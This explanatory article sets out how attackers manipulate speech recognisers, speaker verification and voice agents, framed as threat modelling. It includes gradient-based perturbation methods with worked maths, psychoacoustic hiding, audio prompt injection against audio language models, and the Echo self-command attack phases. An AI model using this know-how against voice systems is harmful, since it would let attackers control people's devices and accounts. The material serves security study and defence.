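# Attacks on Speech and Audio Inputs to AI Systems: What Attackers Need and How to Model the Threat

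## How machines process speech and where sound can be altered

Attacks on speech and audio inputs are deliberate manipulations of sound that make a computer system transcribe, identify or obey the wrong thing. They target speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and speaker verification systems, which decide whether a speaker is who they claim to be. They also target audio language models, which take in sound directly without a separate transcription step, and voice agents, which can act on spoken input through tools such as email, search or payments. Such systems are now common. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

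A threat model for an AI system that takes audio input lists who might attack it, what access they would need and what they could gain. It starts with the path sound takes through the system, because different people can reach different parts of that path.

### One command, from air to action

When someone in a kitchen says "lock the back door" to a smart speaker, the voice travels as pressure waves and mixes with other sounds in the room, such as a television, a fridge and echoes off the walls. An attacker can add sound at this stage without technical access. A guest can speak, a broadcaster can put words into a programme, and anyone who can leave or carry a loudspeaker nearby can play a sound prepared in advance.

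The waves then reach a microphone. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the miniature type used in most voice-controlled devices, in which a thin membrane sits beside a perforated plate. Air pressure bends the membrane, which changes the capacitance between the two and produces a small varying voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the audible range, and a converter samples the result, typically 44,100 times a second. Sampling can only represent frequencies below half the sampling rate, here about 22 kHz, so in theory ultrasound never gets through. But real microphones and amplifiers distort signals slightly, and an attacker with an ultrasonic loudspeaker can use this distortion to create an audible-range signal inside the circuit, before the filter.

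After sampling, the command is a list of numbers, and anyone who handles that list on its way to the model can edit it. That might be malware on the phone, the person at the far end of a call, or whoever produced a recording that the user later uploads. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime and audio* lists three routes for live sound: a browser or mobile app, a server that already receives raw audio from another pipeline, and a telephone call. Transmission also changes the sound, even without an attacker. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that when packets arrive late, the streaming protocol behind ChatGPT's voice mode stretches the audio slightly to cover the gap and then speeds it up. Telephone networks compress the signal and drop parts of it. These distortions can ruin an attacker's precisely computed edits.

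A smart speaker waits for a wake word, a set phrase such as "Alexa", before it accepts arbitrary speech. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues reported that Amazon's Echo accepted its wake word from anyone, while Apple's Siri checked that the phrase came from the enrolled owner. Once activated, both took commands in any voice. Those product details are out of date, but it is still worth asking whether a new device checks who is speaking, both at activation and afterwards. A wake word also doesn't have to be matched exactly. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Siri woke to "Are you serious?". Many newer systems have no wake word. The user taps a button, or a telephone agent answers the call, and every sound from then on is input.

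Next comes feature extraction, which boils the samples down to something a neural network can use. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, set out the classic recipe. Software first finds the stretches that contain speech and cuts them into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. A Fourier transform then works out how much of each frequency every frame contains. The result goes onto the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does:

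m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz.

The range from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the range from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers only about 15. The mel scale therefore preserves more detail at low frequencies, where much of speech lies, than at high ones. A logarithm compresses the intensities, and the classic method applies one more transform to keep only the components that carry most of the information. Newer encoders often skip that last transform and use the mel spectrogram, or start from the raw waveform.

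For each frame, the neural network uses the features to assign a probability to every possible character. A decoder then searches for the most likely overall sequence, tracking several candidates at once, and merges repeated characters, so that "ll-oo-cc-k" becomes "lock". In the newer attention-based recognisers that Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022) survey in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, the decoder chooses each piece of text taking into account the text before it. In both designs, no single frame determines the whole sentence, so an attacker who wants a particular transcript has to shift probabilities throughout the recording. Some transcripts are easier to produce than others. Abdullah and colleagues point out that "lock" is probably easier to turn into "clock" than into "open".

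Feature extraction, the network and the decoder all run on the operator's side. Without a break-in, an insider or poisoned training data, outsiders can influence them only through the sound they send in. The last step turns the text into an action. In 2017 the text selected a command from a fixed list. Today it often goes to a language model with tools, and other text, such as a web page or an incoming email, can also steer what happens. The operator's choice of tools then determines how much harm one wrong sentence can do.

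The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate. Huynh and colleagues give it as

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct text. If "lock the back door" comes out as "unlock the back door", one word in four is wrong and the rate is 25%. If it comes out as "lock back door now", there is one deletion and one insertion, so the rate is 50%, yet the door still gets locked. Word error rate counts words and is blind to consequences. Its direction also flips with the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack, which only seeks an error, succeeds when the rate against the true words is high. A targeted attack, which seeks one chosen output, succeeds when the rate against the attacker's words is low.

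### Small changes, and how to measure them

Many of the attacks in the research literature add something to a sound that was already there. Write x for the original list of samples and δ for a second list of the same length. The model receives

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change, such as its largest single value or its total energy, and ε is the limit the attacker accepts. If the recogniser turns x into "lock the back door" and x + δ into "open the back door", δ is an adversarial perturbation. It is not random noise. Somebody computed it for this effect, in the simplest case by using the model's own weights to find which tiny changes push the output the desired way. Plenty of attacks involve no δ at all: a replayed recording, a cloned voice and an instruction spoken out loud are all complete sounds in their own right.

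Papers usually report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, the power of the original sound relative to the added change. In terms of average (root-mean-square) amplitude A,

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(A_speech / A_δ).

A higher speech-to-perturbation ratio means a smaller change to the audio. At 35 dB, the speech has about 56 times the amplitude of the perturbation (10^(35/20)) and about 3,200 times its power. At 20 dB, it has 10 times the amplitude, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

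A perturbation at 35 dB can still be audible, because perceived loudness shrinks much more slowly than power. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a sound's intensity must increase eightfold for it to seem twice as loud. By that rule, a perturbation at 35 dB, played by itself, would still seem roughly a fifteenth as loud as the speech. The ratio is also an average over the recording, so it does not show whether the change occurs during a loud vowel or in the silence between two words.

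### Why people and machines hear differently

Where the change sits matters because of auditory masking. A loud sound makes quieter sounds hard or impossible to hear if they are close to it in frequency, or come just before or after it. Audio compression has relied on this for decades. Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrete Audio Tokens* that traditional codecs discard what the listener would not perceive. An attacker can instead put the perturbation in those masked parts of the signal. Masking does not hide it from the recogniser, whose features register energy whether or not a person could notice it, and whose network may have learned to use patterns that no listener relies on.

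Attackers can also use frequencies that people can't hear. Human hearing ranges from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and the upper limit falls with age, but microphone hardware responds to vibrations outside that range.

The Fourier transform gives the strength and phase of each frequency in a frame, where phase is the wave's position in its cycle. Classic features keep the strength and discard the phase. Two waveforms can therefore produce almost the same features even though one sounds badly mangled, and an attacker can use this to make a command that people dismiss as noise. These attacks target hand-designed signal processing that many recognisers share, so Abdullah and colleagues argue that they depend less on the details of any one model. This argument is weaker for systems that start from the raw waveform, because it still contains the phase.

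People also have some advantages over machines in following speech, because they draw on sight, two ears, memory and a sense of what is likely in the circumstances. A listener who hears "open the back door" in a pop song will probably dismiss it as a lyric.

### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification shares the front half of this chain, from microphone to features, and then parts company with it. Its network condenses the whole utterance into a single list of a few hundred numbers, an embedding, trained so that recordings of one person land close together whatever the words. When a customer enrols, the system stores an embedding e. When someone later claims to be that customer, it computes a new embedding t and compares the two, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

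s = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖).

With only two numbers per embedding, e = (3, 4) and t = (4, 3) give s = 24/25 = 0.96, while e = (3, 4) and t = (5, 0) give s = 15/25 = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the system accepts the first claim and refuses the second.

Where to put the threshold is a choice between two kinds of mistake, refusing the right person and accepting the wrong one. Here is an invented test with 200 attempts by genuine customers and 1,000 by strangers:

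| Threshold | Genuine attempts refused | Strangers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 (1%) | 90 (9%) |
| 0.6 | 8 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| 0.7 | 24 (12%) | 5 (0.5%) |

The equal error rate is the value at which the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, here 4%. It is useful for comparing systems, but a bank is unlikely to set its login threshold at the point where they are equal. The equal error rate also depends on which strangers were used in the test. If they were ordinary people speaking in their own voices, it is a poor guide to how often the system would accept a fraudster using a cloned voice.

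Speaker verification is in one respect an easier target than speech recognition, because the attacker only has to push one score past a threshold, not produce a whole sentence. Anyone who can reach the microphone or the call can try a recording of the customer, a synthetic copy of the customer's voice or a perturbed sample of their own. Enrolment is also exposed, since an attacker who enrols under someone else's name does not need to fool the comparison afterwards. Li and colleagues distinguish systems that expect a fixed phrase, accept any speech or prompt the speaker with text. A fresh prompt each time makes an old recording less useful.

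### Models that take in sound directly

An audio language model replaces the recogniser's decoder with a full language model. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three usual parts: an encoder that turns sound into numerical representations, an adapter that fits these to the language model's input space, and the language model itself.

Some systems connect the audio encoder to the language model with discrete audio tokens. The encoder produces a vector for each short frame, and a quantiser replaces it with the best match in a learned codebook and passes on only that entry's index number. Many systems use several codebooks, which gives several tokens per frame. In the comparison by Mousavi and colleagues, rates range from 12.5 frames a second for the tokeniser Mimi to 75 or 150 for EnCodec, so a two-second command takes 25 to 300 frames. The language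 model processes these tokens much as it processes pieces of text. Other systems skip the codebook and feed continuous features through the adapter, which keeps more acoustic detail. Some models combine both methods.

Quantisation removes the effect of a small δ only if every frame stays on the same codebook entry. A slightly larger δ can push a frame across a boundary and change its token. This jump also blocks the usual method of computing perturbations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* by replacing the hard choice of token with a smooth approximation, and they hijacked models of all three designs.

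For a threat model, it matters more whether the system converts sound to text before making a decision. In a cascaded design, a recogniser writes a transcript, which is the language model's only input. An end-to-end design has no transcription step. OpenAI has shipped both. It describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models (speech to text, language model, text to speech) and its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, as a single model that processed audio itself.

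Product labels do not reliably show which design a system uses. ElevenLabs sells its Eleven Realtime models as speech-to-speech, but Kim's *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (2026) explains that they are cascades inside. Kim counts this as an advantage because every step produces text that the operator can inspect and filter. A filter can stop a transcript that looks suspicious, but it may miss "open the back door", which looks like any other command. GPT‑Live‑1, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026, mixes the designs. One model listens and speaks at the same time and can hand reasoning and tool calls to a separate text model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). It also supplies transcripts, but the voice model does not wait for them. Uberti and Malkani describe the newest message in the record as provisional, with its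 text and speaker still subject to change, so a safety check that waits for the final version may come after the reply has begun.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared audio language models with cascades built on the same underlying language model. One of them, Ultravox, behaved much like its cascade. When sorting news stories by topic, the two had an agreement of 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio matched its cascade less closely, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks where the words suffice. When Billa erased the directions inside each model that encoded text, accuracy fell to almost nothing in both. These models seem to build something like a transcript internally, but an operator cannot read or filter it.

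Billa also added the babble of other voices to the speech. At 0 dB, the stronger cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the three tasks. This is a reason to prefer cascades in noisy places, but it is weak evidence about attacks because babble is not designed to mislead a model and the models tested are older than those now on sale.

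Whether or not they are end-to-end, these systems process more than their users' voices. Chen and colleagues list other sources of audio: a clip that the user uploads and asks about, another participant's audio in an online meeting, and media that an agent fetches on its own from web pages or messages. In each case, a third party controls the audio but not what the user says or types. The model may still treat part of that audio as an instruction, because it receives spoken requests and speech to be analysed through the same channel. When an agent fetches a file that no person will play, the perturbation δ does not have to be small.

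## Describing the attacker: goal, access, knowledge and budget

A threat model describes an attacker by answering seven questions: what they want, who they are, where their sound enters the system, what they know, how many attempts they get, who must not notice, and what the attack costs. The answers can distinguish two attackers who put the same sentence into the same transcript. One might hide it in a file that an agent will fetch and no person will play, while the other has to play it to a smart speaker without alerting the family eating dinner next to it.

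### Goal, identity and way in

The goal determines how much of the output the attacker has to control. A targeted attack succeeds only if every word matches the attacker's chosen text, while an untargeted attack needs only one wrong word. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of callers who know that a surveillance system transcribes their calls. Any wrong transcript is enough for them, as long as the person at the other end can still follow the conversation. Other attackers want a device to miss its wake word or a recogniser to produce no transcript. In attacks on speaker verification, the goal is to make the system accept a false identity.

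Many attackers want the system to perform an action rather than produce a particular transcript. This gives them more freedom, because "open the back door" and "unlock the back door" may have the same effect. But the action may also require a PIN or a spoken confirmation, and word error rate doesn't measure those obstacles.

The attacker may be the user, such as a caller who pretends to be a bank's customer or someone who tries to get a voice agent to break its operator's rules. This attacker controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone in the room. A third party has to get sound into someone else's session. If the user is present, that sound competes with the user's speech, and the user may hear it, or notice the reply and cancel. If nobody is home, the attacker avoids both problems but also has to start the session.

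Abdullah and colleagues distinguish attacks by how the sound reaches the system, which can be directly as a file, through the air, over the telephone network or by some other lossy route, such as MP3 compression. They rank the file as the easiest because nothing is lost on the way. This ranking matters for finely computed perturbations, but an attacker who simply speaks can use any of these routes, because room noise and phone compression have little effect on how well a recogniser transcribes ordinary speech.

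### What the attacker knows

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues sort an attacker's knowledge into five categories, which roughly follow the order of processing:

| Category | What the attacker would know |
| --- | --- |
| Task | What the system does, and what data it learned from |
| Preprocessing | How it resamples, filters and removes noise |
| Feature extraction | How it turns samples into features |
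| Inference | The network's architecture and weights |
| Decoding | How it turns probabilities into words |

A white-box attacker knows all five, and a grey-box attacker knows only some. The survey's example of a grey-box target is Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition service, whose task and feature extraction were public at the time. A black-box attacker knows only the task, for instance that the target transcribes English. A no-box attacker does not know even the task. The callers under surveillance are no-box attackers because they know only that someone records and transcribes their calls.

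The scheme treats knowledge of one component in a category as knowledge of the whole category. This is too coarse for inference, because a company can publish a network's architecture but keep secret the weights that let an attacker compute a perturbation directly. The categories also predate today's audio language models. For a voice agent, it may matter more whether the attacker knows the operator's written instructions, the available tools and the checks that run before a tool call, none of which the five categories cover.

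### How much a black-box attacker can try

"Black-box" describes what an attacker doesn't know and leaves open what they can try. Take an example from Abdullah and colleagues, in which a recogniser gives "lock" a probability of 90%, "look" 7% and "lokk" 3%. An attacker who sees these scores might edit the audio slightly, find that "lock" has dropped to 85%, and keep the edit. An attacker who sees only the final text would get "lock" both times and learn nothing. Both are black-box in the everyday sense, and so are several others:

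| Access | What comes back | What the attacker can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A transcription service with confidence scores | Text and scores, as often as the attacker pays | Whether each small edit helps |
| The same service without scores | Text | Whether the words changed |
| The same model of smart speaker, at home | A light, a spoken reply or an action | Whether a whole command works in that room |
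| A few calls to the real target | Acceptance or refusal | Very little before a lockout |
| None | Nothing | Nothing, so the attack has to work blind |

Attacks made without the model's weights vary widely in how many queries they need. In 2020 figures, attacks that worked out a perturbation from repeated queries needed hundreds of thousands for a single piece of audio, while attacks that exploited the signal processing needed fewer than 15 and took seconds. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per query, an online service would charge $200 for an attack that takes 200,000 queries. Playing every version to a smart speaker, at ten seconds each, would take 23 days of continuous playback. A bank that locks the account after three failed logins would block the attack.

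A threat model should count rehearsals and live attempts separately, because an attacker who owns the same model of speaker as the victim can practise for weeks where the victim can't hear and then need only one live attempt. The labels used in the literature don't specify either number. For example, Abdullah and colleagues classify Kenansville, an attack that garbles the transcripts of phone calls, as no-box but list 15 queries for it.

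An operator may also notice thousands of queries with near-identical recordings from one account, so an attacker may need to avoid detection by the operator as well as the user, anyone else in the room and the person at the other end of a call. The survey sorts attack audio by how a listener would perceive it: inaudible sound, noise, or "clean" audio, such as a song that sounds normal but contains a hidden command. An attacker can also wait until nobody is listening and use plain speech. Sometimes the command must stay secret even after it has been carried out, since a purchase, for example, produces an email receipt that could reveal it.

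Published papers are a poor guide to the time and effort an attack requires. Abdullah and colleagues tabulated 18 attacks and found no time figure for 13 of them. The other five took from seconds to 32 hours. Such figures would not normally include the work of inventing the method, which later attackers may not have to repeat.

### An ordinary command, played out loud

At a minimum, an attacker needs a wake word, a command and a way to make a sound near the microphone. Burger King used all three on 12 April 2017 in a 15-second television advert that ended with an actor asking Google's assistant what the Whopper burger was. Phones and smart speakers around the country responded by reading from the burger's Wikipedia page, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. The advertising agency said thousands of devices were involved, but it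 gave that figure in its entry for an advertising award, the Cannes Lions (2017), and so had a strong incentive to choose a large number.

NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug* reports that Google stopped the activations in less than three hours. Its speakers still answered when a live person asked the same question, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017), so the block apparently matched the recording rather than the words. Burger King got around it the same evening by airing slightly different versions, according to Price (2017), a lawyer, in *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*. Price adds that Burger King had recently replaced the Wikipedia text with advertising copy, and that other people then edited it to list toenail clippings among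 the ingredients. Anyone who could edit the page could therefore choose the answer to the advertiser's question.

Smart speaker makers have the same problem with their own adverts. Two months earlier, Google's Super Bowl advert had activated some viewers' devices (Reisinger, *Google Home's Super Bowl Ad Caused an Unexpected Activity*, 2017). Before the following year's game, Amazon said acoustic fingerprinting could distinguish its own advert from customers' speech, according to Fortune (2018). Fingerprinting suits a company's own campaign because the company has the recording in advance, whereas a hostile broadcaster would not supply one.

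An attacker who can wake a voice assistant may still be unable to make it complete a command. In January 2017, a San Diego news presenter said on air, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'", in an item about a child's accidental purchase. *TV station in San Diego fields complaints* (Leininger, 2017) reports that viewers complained their own devices then tried to order dollhouses. Other outlets reported this as a wave of unwanted orders, but the fact-checking site Snopes could not find any viewer who had received one. Amazon told Snopes that a voice purchase required a spoken "yes" after the request, and Snopes could not get its own devices to order anything without it.

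These incidents are nearly ten years old, but the weakness remains. Google and Amazon acknowledge that television and radio can still set off their devices by mistake, according to *Váš telefon i reproduktor vás neustále odposlouchávají*, a recent Czech guide from Centrum.cz that covers iOS 27. The potential audience is large, since the Pew Research Center found AI-linked smart speakers in 35% of US homes (Coats, 2026, *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds*).

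### An Echo that gives itself commands

An attack delivered through a television advert needs a television near the target. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) needed no external loudspeaker because they made Amazon's Echo Dot pick up and carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker.

*Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (Esposito, 2023), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, divides such an attack into six phases. In reconnaissance, the attacker picks a product and learns its wake words and commands. In "audio weaponization", the attacker prepares the recording. The attacker then needs an initial foothold, a way to play audio on the victim's device. Exploitation occurs when the device accepts the command, persistence means keeping control, and "actions on objectives" covers whatever the attacker set out to do. An attacker who loses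 the connection can restart from the foothold phase.

The first two phases took little skill. Esposito assumes an attacker who knows which assistant to target but not its training data, features, learning algorithm or parameters. Echo owners could choose from four wake words, so an attacker who didn't know which one the owner had picked could prepare recordings for all four. The commands were ordinary synthetic speech from a commercial service.

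Gaining the foothold was harder, and Esposito and colleagues found two ways that worked. In the first, the victim opened a malicious "skill" (a third-party voice app for Alexa), perhaps because its name sounded like that of a legitimate one, and the skill tuned the Echo to a radio station that the attacker controlled. This could reach many homes at once. In the second, a visitor paired a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds and required no PIN, and the phone could reconnect later. A third method, using a skill to play a short audio clip, failed because the Echo paused the clip as soon as it detected the wake word, which cut off the command. Radio and Bluetooth audio kept playing, only more quietly.

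That drop in volume still spoiled long commands until the researchers found a second vulnerability. Under certain conditions, the Echo treated Bluetooth playback as finished while it was still playing and no longer turned it down. Without this vulnerability, none of the three best synthetic voices dialed a full phone number. With it, the best voice succeeded in more than 90% of attempts when the Echo stood close to other objects, which reflected the sound back to it. The third vulnerability let a skill stay open in silence for more than an hour, although Amazon's rules allowed ten seconds. During that time, whatever the user said went to the attacker's skill, which could relay Alexa's real answers and add a request for a PIN.

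After solving the volume problem, the researchers turned off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a chosen number in 11 of 15, changed a calendar in 8 of 9 and bought something from Amazon in 5 of 5, though one purchase was the wrong item. They used their own accounts, and the samples are small. A method that works 55% of the time would still succeed in all five attempts about once in every twenty sets of five. But the purchases do show a limit of the safeguard that Amazon described to Snopes. Requiring a spoken "yes" stops a stray sentence on the news from placing an order, but the researchers knew about the requirement and added a "yes" to their recording.

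Esposito and colleagues also tested whether people would notice the commands, with six users in three households. Everyone in the same room or in an adjacent room with the door open heard them. Nobody heard them from a non-adjacent room at least seven metres away, although one person thought Alexa had said something. The researchers could reconnect and give commands from outside each of the three homes, so an attacker could wait for the occupants to go out or go to sleep.

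They tried to avoid the waiting by hiding commands in music, but this was a worse attack than plain speech at the right moment. At best, 2% of the music samples got the Echo to carry out a complete command, and the most effective ones worked again only about 15% of the time. If each replay were independent, playing one of these ten times would raise the chance of at least one success to about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰), but each replay would also give the household another chance to notice.

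Users can also notice something odd without recognising an attack. When the six users unknowingly talked to the malicious skill, it captured all 41 of their commands. All six noticed that the replies were slow and blamed a bug. One restarted the device after seeing its light blink, and the others carried on.

The researchers reported all three vulnerabilities to Amazon in January 2021. By Esposito's account, Amazon rated the report as medium severity and, about a year later, blocked the radio route and the long silences in the form the researchers had demonstrated. The thesis mentions no fix for the Bluetooth route. NIST, the US standards agency, rated the self-issue vulnerability 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical. The score is for an attacker who works over a network and needs nothing from the user, but the radio route needed the victim to open a skill, and the Bluetooth route needed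 someone nearby. If a threat model recorded who the attacker was and where the sound entered, the two routes would have separate entries and probably separate ratings.

The success rates come from a third-generation Echo Dot. The researchers confirmed the basic flaw on the fourth generation, but the rates can't be assumed to hold for a device on sale now. The design question is still relevant because any product that plays other people's audio next to its own open microphone gives those people a possible way to attack it.

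### A profile for any attack

The seven questions apply to attackers who have a model's weights, an ultrasonic loudspeaker or a cloned voice. An attack with two entry points, like the one on the Echo, needs a profile for each.

| Question | What to record | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | Chosen text, any error, silence, a false identity or an action | |
| Who is the attacker? | The user or a third party, and whether the user is present | |
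| Where does the sound enter? | The air, the microphone's circuitry, a phone call, a live stream or a file | |
| What does the attacker know? | Task, preprocessing, feature extraction, inference and decoding; for a voice agent, also its instructions, tools and checks | |
| How many attempts are possible? | Rehearsals and live attempts, and what comes back each time: scores, text, a visible result or nothing | |
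| Who must not notice? | The user, bystanders, the other party to a call or the operator, and for how long | |
| What does it cost? | Time, money and equipment | |

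## Attackers who have the model's weights

An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate how to change a sound instead of guessing. In training, software measures how wrong the output is, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights. The attacker does much the same calculation but adjusts the sound instead of the weights.

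### From a target transcript to a changed waveform

Suppose the attacker has a recording x of "lock the back door" and wants the recogniser to write "open the back door". The ideal δ is the quietest one that produces exactly that text. But the text either matches or doesn't, and a failed attempt gives no hint about what to try next. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no condition with a quantity that changes gradually:

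minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), while δ stays below a volume ceiling τ.

Here t is the target transcript. The first term is the sum of the squared changes, so it grows as the perturbation gets louder. The loss ℓ is high when the model assigns the target a low probability and falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. The number c sets how much extra noise the attacker will accept for a given improvement in the loss. After each success, the attacker lowers the ceiling τ and repeats the search until it finds no quieter solution.

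*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes the search as a loop. The attacker runs the sound through the model and measures the loss. Software then computes the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise if each audio sample increased slightly. The attacker moves every sample slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. The software computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the network and the feature extraction to the waveform. This requires the weights because they determine how strongly each stage responds to the one before.

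The arithmetic fits on paper for an invented recogniser that knows two words, "lock" and "open", and hears recordings of only two samples. It computes a score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ and gives "open" the probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the recording x = (0.10, 0.30), the score is −0.5 and P is 38%, so it writes "lock". The loss for the target "open" is −ln P, and its gradient is

−(1 − P) · (4, −3) = (−2.49, 1.87).

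The loss falls if the first sample goes up and the second goes down. Moving each sample in that direction by 0.02 times the size of its gradient gives the first row of changes below. In the next round, the size penalty also counts. Its gradient, 2δ = (0.10, −0.07), pulls the samples slightly back towards the original recording. With c = 1, the gradients of the loss and the penalty add up to (−2.09, 1.57).

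| Round | δ | Score z | P("open") | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (0, 0) | −0.50 | 38% | 0.97 |
| 1 | (0.050, −0.037) | −0.19 | 45% | 0.79 |
| 2 | (0.092, −0.069) | 0.07 | 52% | 0.66 |

After two rounds the recogniser outputs "open". An attacker without the weights might have raised both samples by 0.08, about as large a change overall, and P would have reached only 40%.

The changes in this example are large compared with the recording because they are spread over only two samples. One second of speech often has 16,000. If each sample had a weight of about 3.5, positive or negative, shifting each sample by roughly 0.00001 would be enough to change the recognized word.

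Real recognisers are harder to attack because the best direction changes as the audio changes. Carlini and Wagner tried one large step in the direction of the first gradient. The loss dropped at first, then levelled off well before the target text appeared. A single step was enough to cause some error, but producing a chosen sentence took many small steps, with a new gradient computed for each.

A real recogniser also needs a loss for whole sentences. DeepSpeech, the open-source system they attacked, gives a probability for every character in each of 50 frames a second, and many different frame-by-frame spellings reduce to the same text. Its loss function, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all of them:

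ℓ = −log Σ_π Π_i P_i(π_i),

where π runs over every spelling that reduces to the target and P_i(π_i) is the probability of its character in frame i. Take two frames and the target "a". The model could write "a" in both frames, or "a" in one and a blank in the other. If the probability of "a" is 0.6 in the first frame and 0.3 in the second, with blanks making up the rest, the total is 0.18 + 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.72. The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance where each letter should go.

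### Every target reached

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public collection and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. They reached the target every time, counting even a single misspelling as a failure. One attack took about an hour on a consumer graphics card, or a few minutes each when they ran ten at once.

They describe the altered recordings as over 99.9% similar to the originals, but they measured peak level. On average, the loudest point of the perturbation was 31 dB below that of the recording, or about 3% of its amplitude (10^(−31/20)). Squaring this gives less than 0.1%, which is probably where the similarity figure comes from. The gap varied a lot between recordings, with a 95% interval from 45 dB to 15 dB. At 15 dB, the perturbation's peak is 18% of the recording's.

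Some targets needed louder perturbations than others, with each extra character adding about 0.1 dB. Making classical music transcribe as speech took a perturbation only 20 dB below the music, and reaching the maximum of 50 characters a second took one 18 dB below the original. Making the recogniser write nothing was easiest, with a perturbation more than 45 dB below the original. This helps explain why longer recordings were easier to turn into a given sentence, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and keep those that do.

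Random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of normal speech removed the effect of the quietest perturbations. Perturbations had to be about 10 dB louder to survive such noise and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. None of them still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone.

DeepSpeech is now outdated, but the method carries over to newer models. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) tested the single-step version, which needs little compute, on Whisper, OpenAI's openly released family of recognisers. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 19 dB, the word error rate of the smallest Whisper rose from 5.6% to 26.7%. Distil-Whisper large-v3, a compact version of a much larger model, rose only from 2.1% to 6.4%. These figures overstate what an outsider could achieve, because Aravindhan and colleagues changed Whisper's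 features directly, and an outsider can usually send only sound.

With many steps, they also made Distil-Whisper output text they had chosen. They changed "call 911" to "call 999" at 31 dB and "open Youtube" to "uninstall Youtube" at 22 dB. Turning a line from a novel into a command to cancel a schedule needed a change at 15 dB. These are single examples without a success rate, but they suggest that an attacker does best with a harmful sentence close to what the user already said.

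### Hiding the change where people can't hear it

Schönherr and colleagues used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to limit how much the attack could add at each frequency. This method uses auditory masking, which a plain volume limit does not use because it treats all frequencies alike. The researchers also calculated which stretch of the recording best suited each part of the target text.

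The attack targeted Kaldi, a popular open-source toolkit for speech recognition. It succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor for a ten-second file. Listeners transcribed the original words as accurately as before, and none of them made out the hidden words. The added noise was sometimes audible, but a listener who hears a slightly poor recording has no reason to suspect that it contains a command.

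Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put masking into the objective itself. They minimised

ℓ_net(f(x + δ), t) + α · ℓ_mask(x, δ),

where f is the recogniser, ℓ_net measures how far its output is from the target, and ℓ_mask is the average over all frequencies k of

max(p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0).

Here p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ_x(k) is the level below which the original recording masks it. If the recording masks everything under 40 dB at some frequency, a perturbation at 35 dB adds nothing to the penalty there, and one at 46 dB adds 6. The perturbation can therefore contain a lot of energy as long as the speech masks it.

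Minimising both terms from the start worked badly, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that produced the target, then removed the volume limit and pushed the perturbation under the masking threshold. They raised α whenever the attack still worked and lowered it when it failed. The method produced every full-sentence target on Lingvo, a recogniser that was state of the art at the time. In a listening study, the changes were effectively imperceptible, while listeners could hear those made by Carlini and Wagner's attack.

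Lossy compression discards masked sounds, so compressing or filtering the audio before recognition should remove much of a perturbation hidden this way. How much would remain depends on the codec and the attack. The attacker can also prepare for compression, as Carlini and Wagner did when they included MP3 compression in the calculation and accepted a louder perturbation. If the attacker knows about the filter, its main effect may be to make the perturbation more audible, which helps only if someone is listening.

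### One sound for every recording

The attacks described so far require the whole recording in advance and a new calculation for each recording. A universal perturbation avoids both requirements. The attacker optimises one sound over many recordings so that it also works on speech the attacker has never heard.

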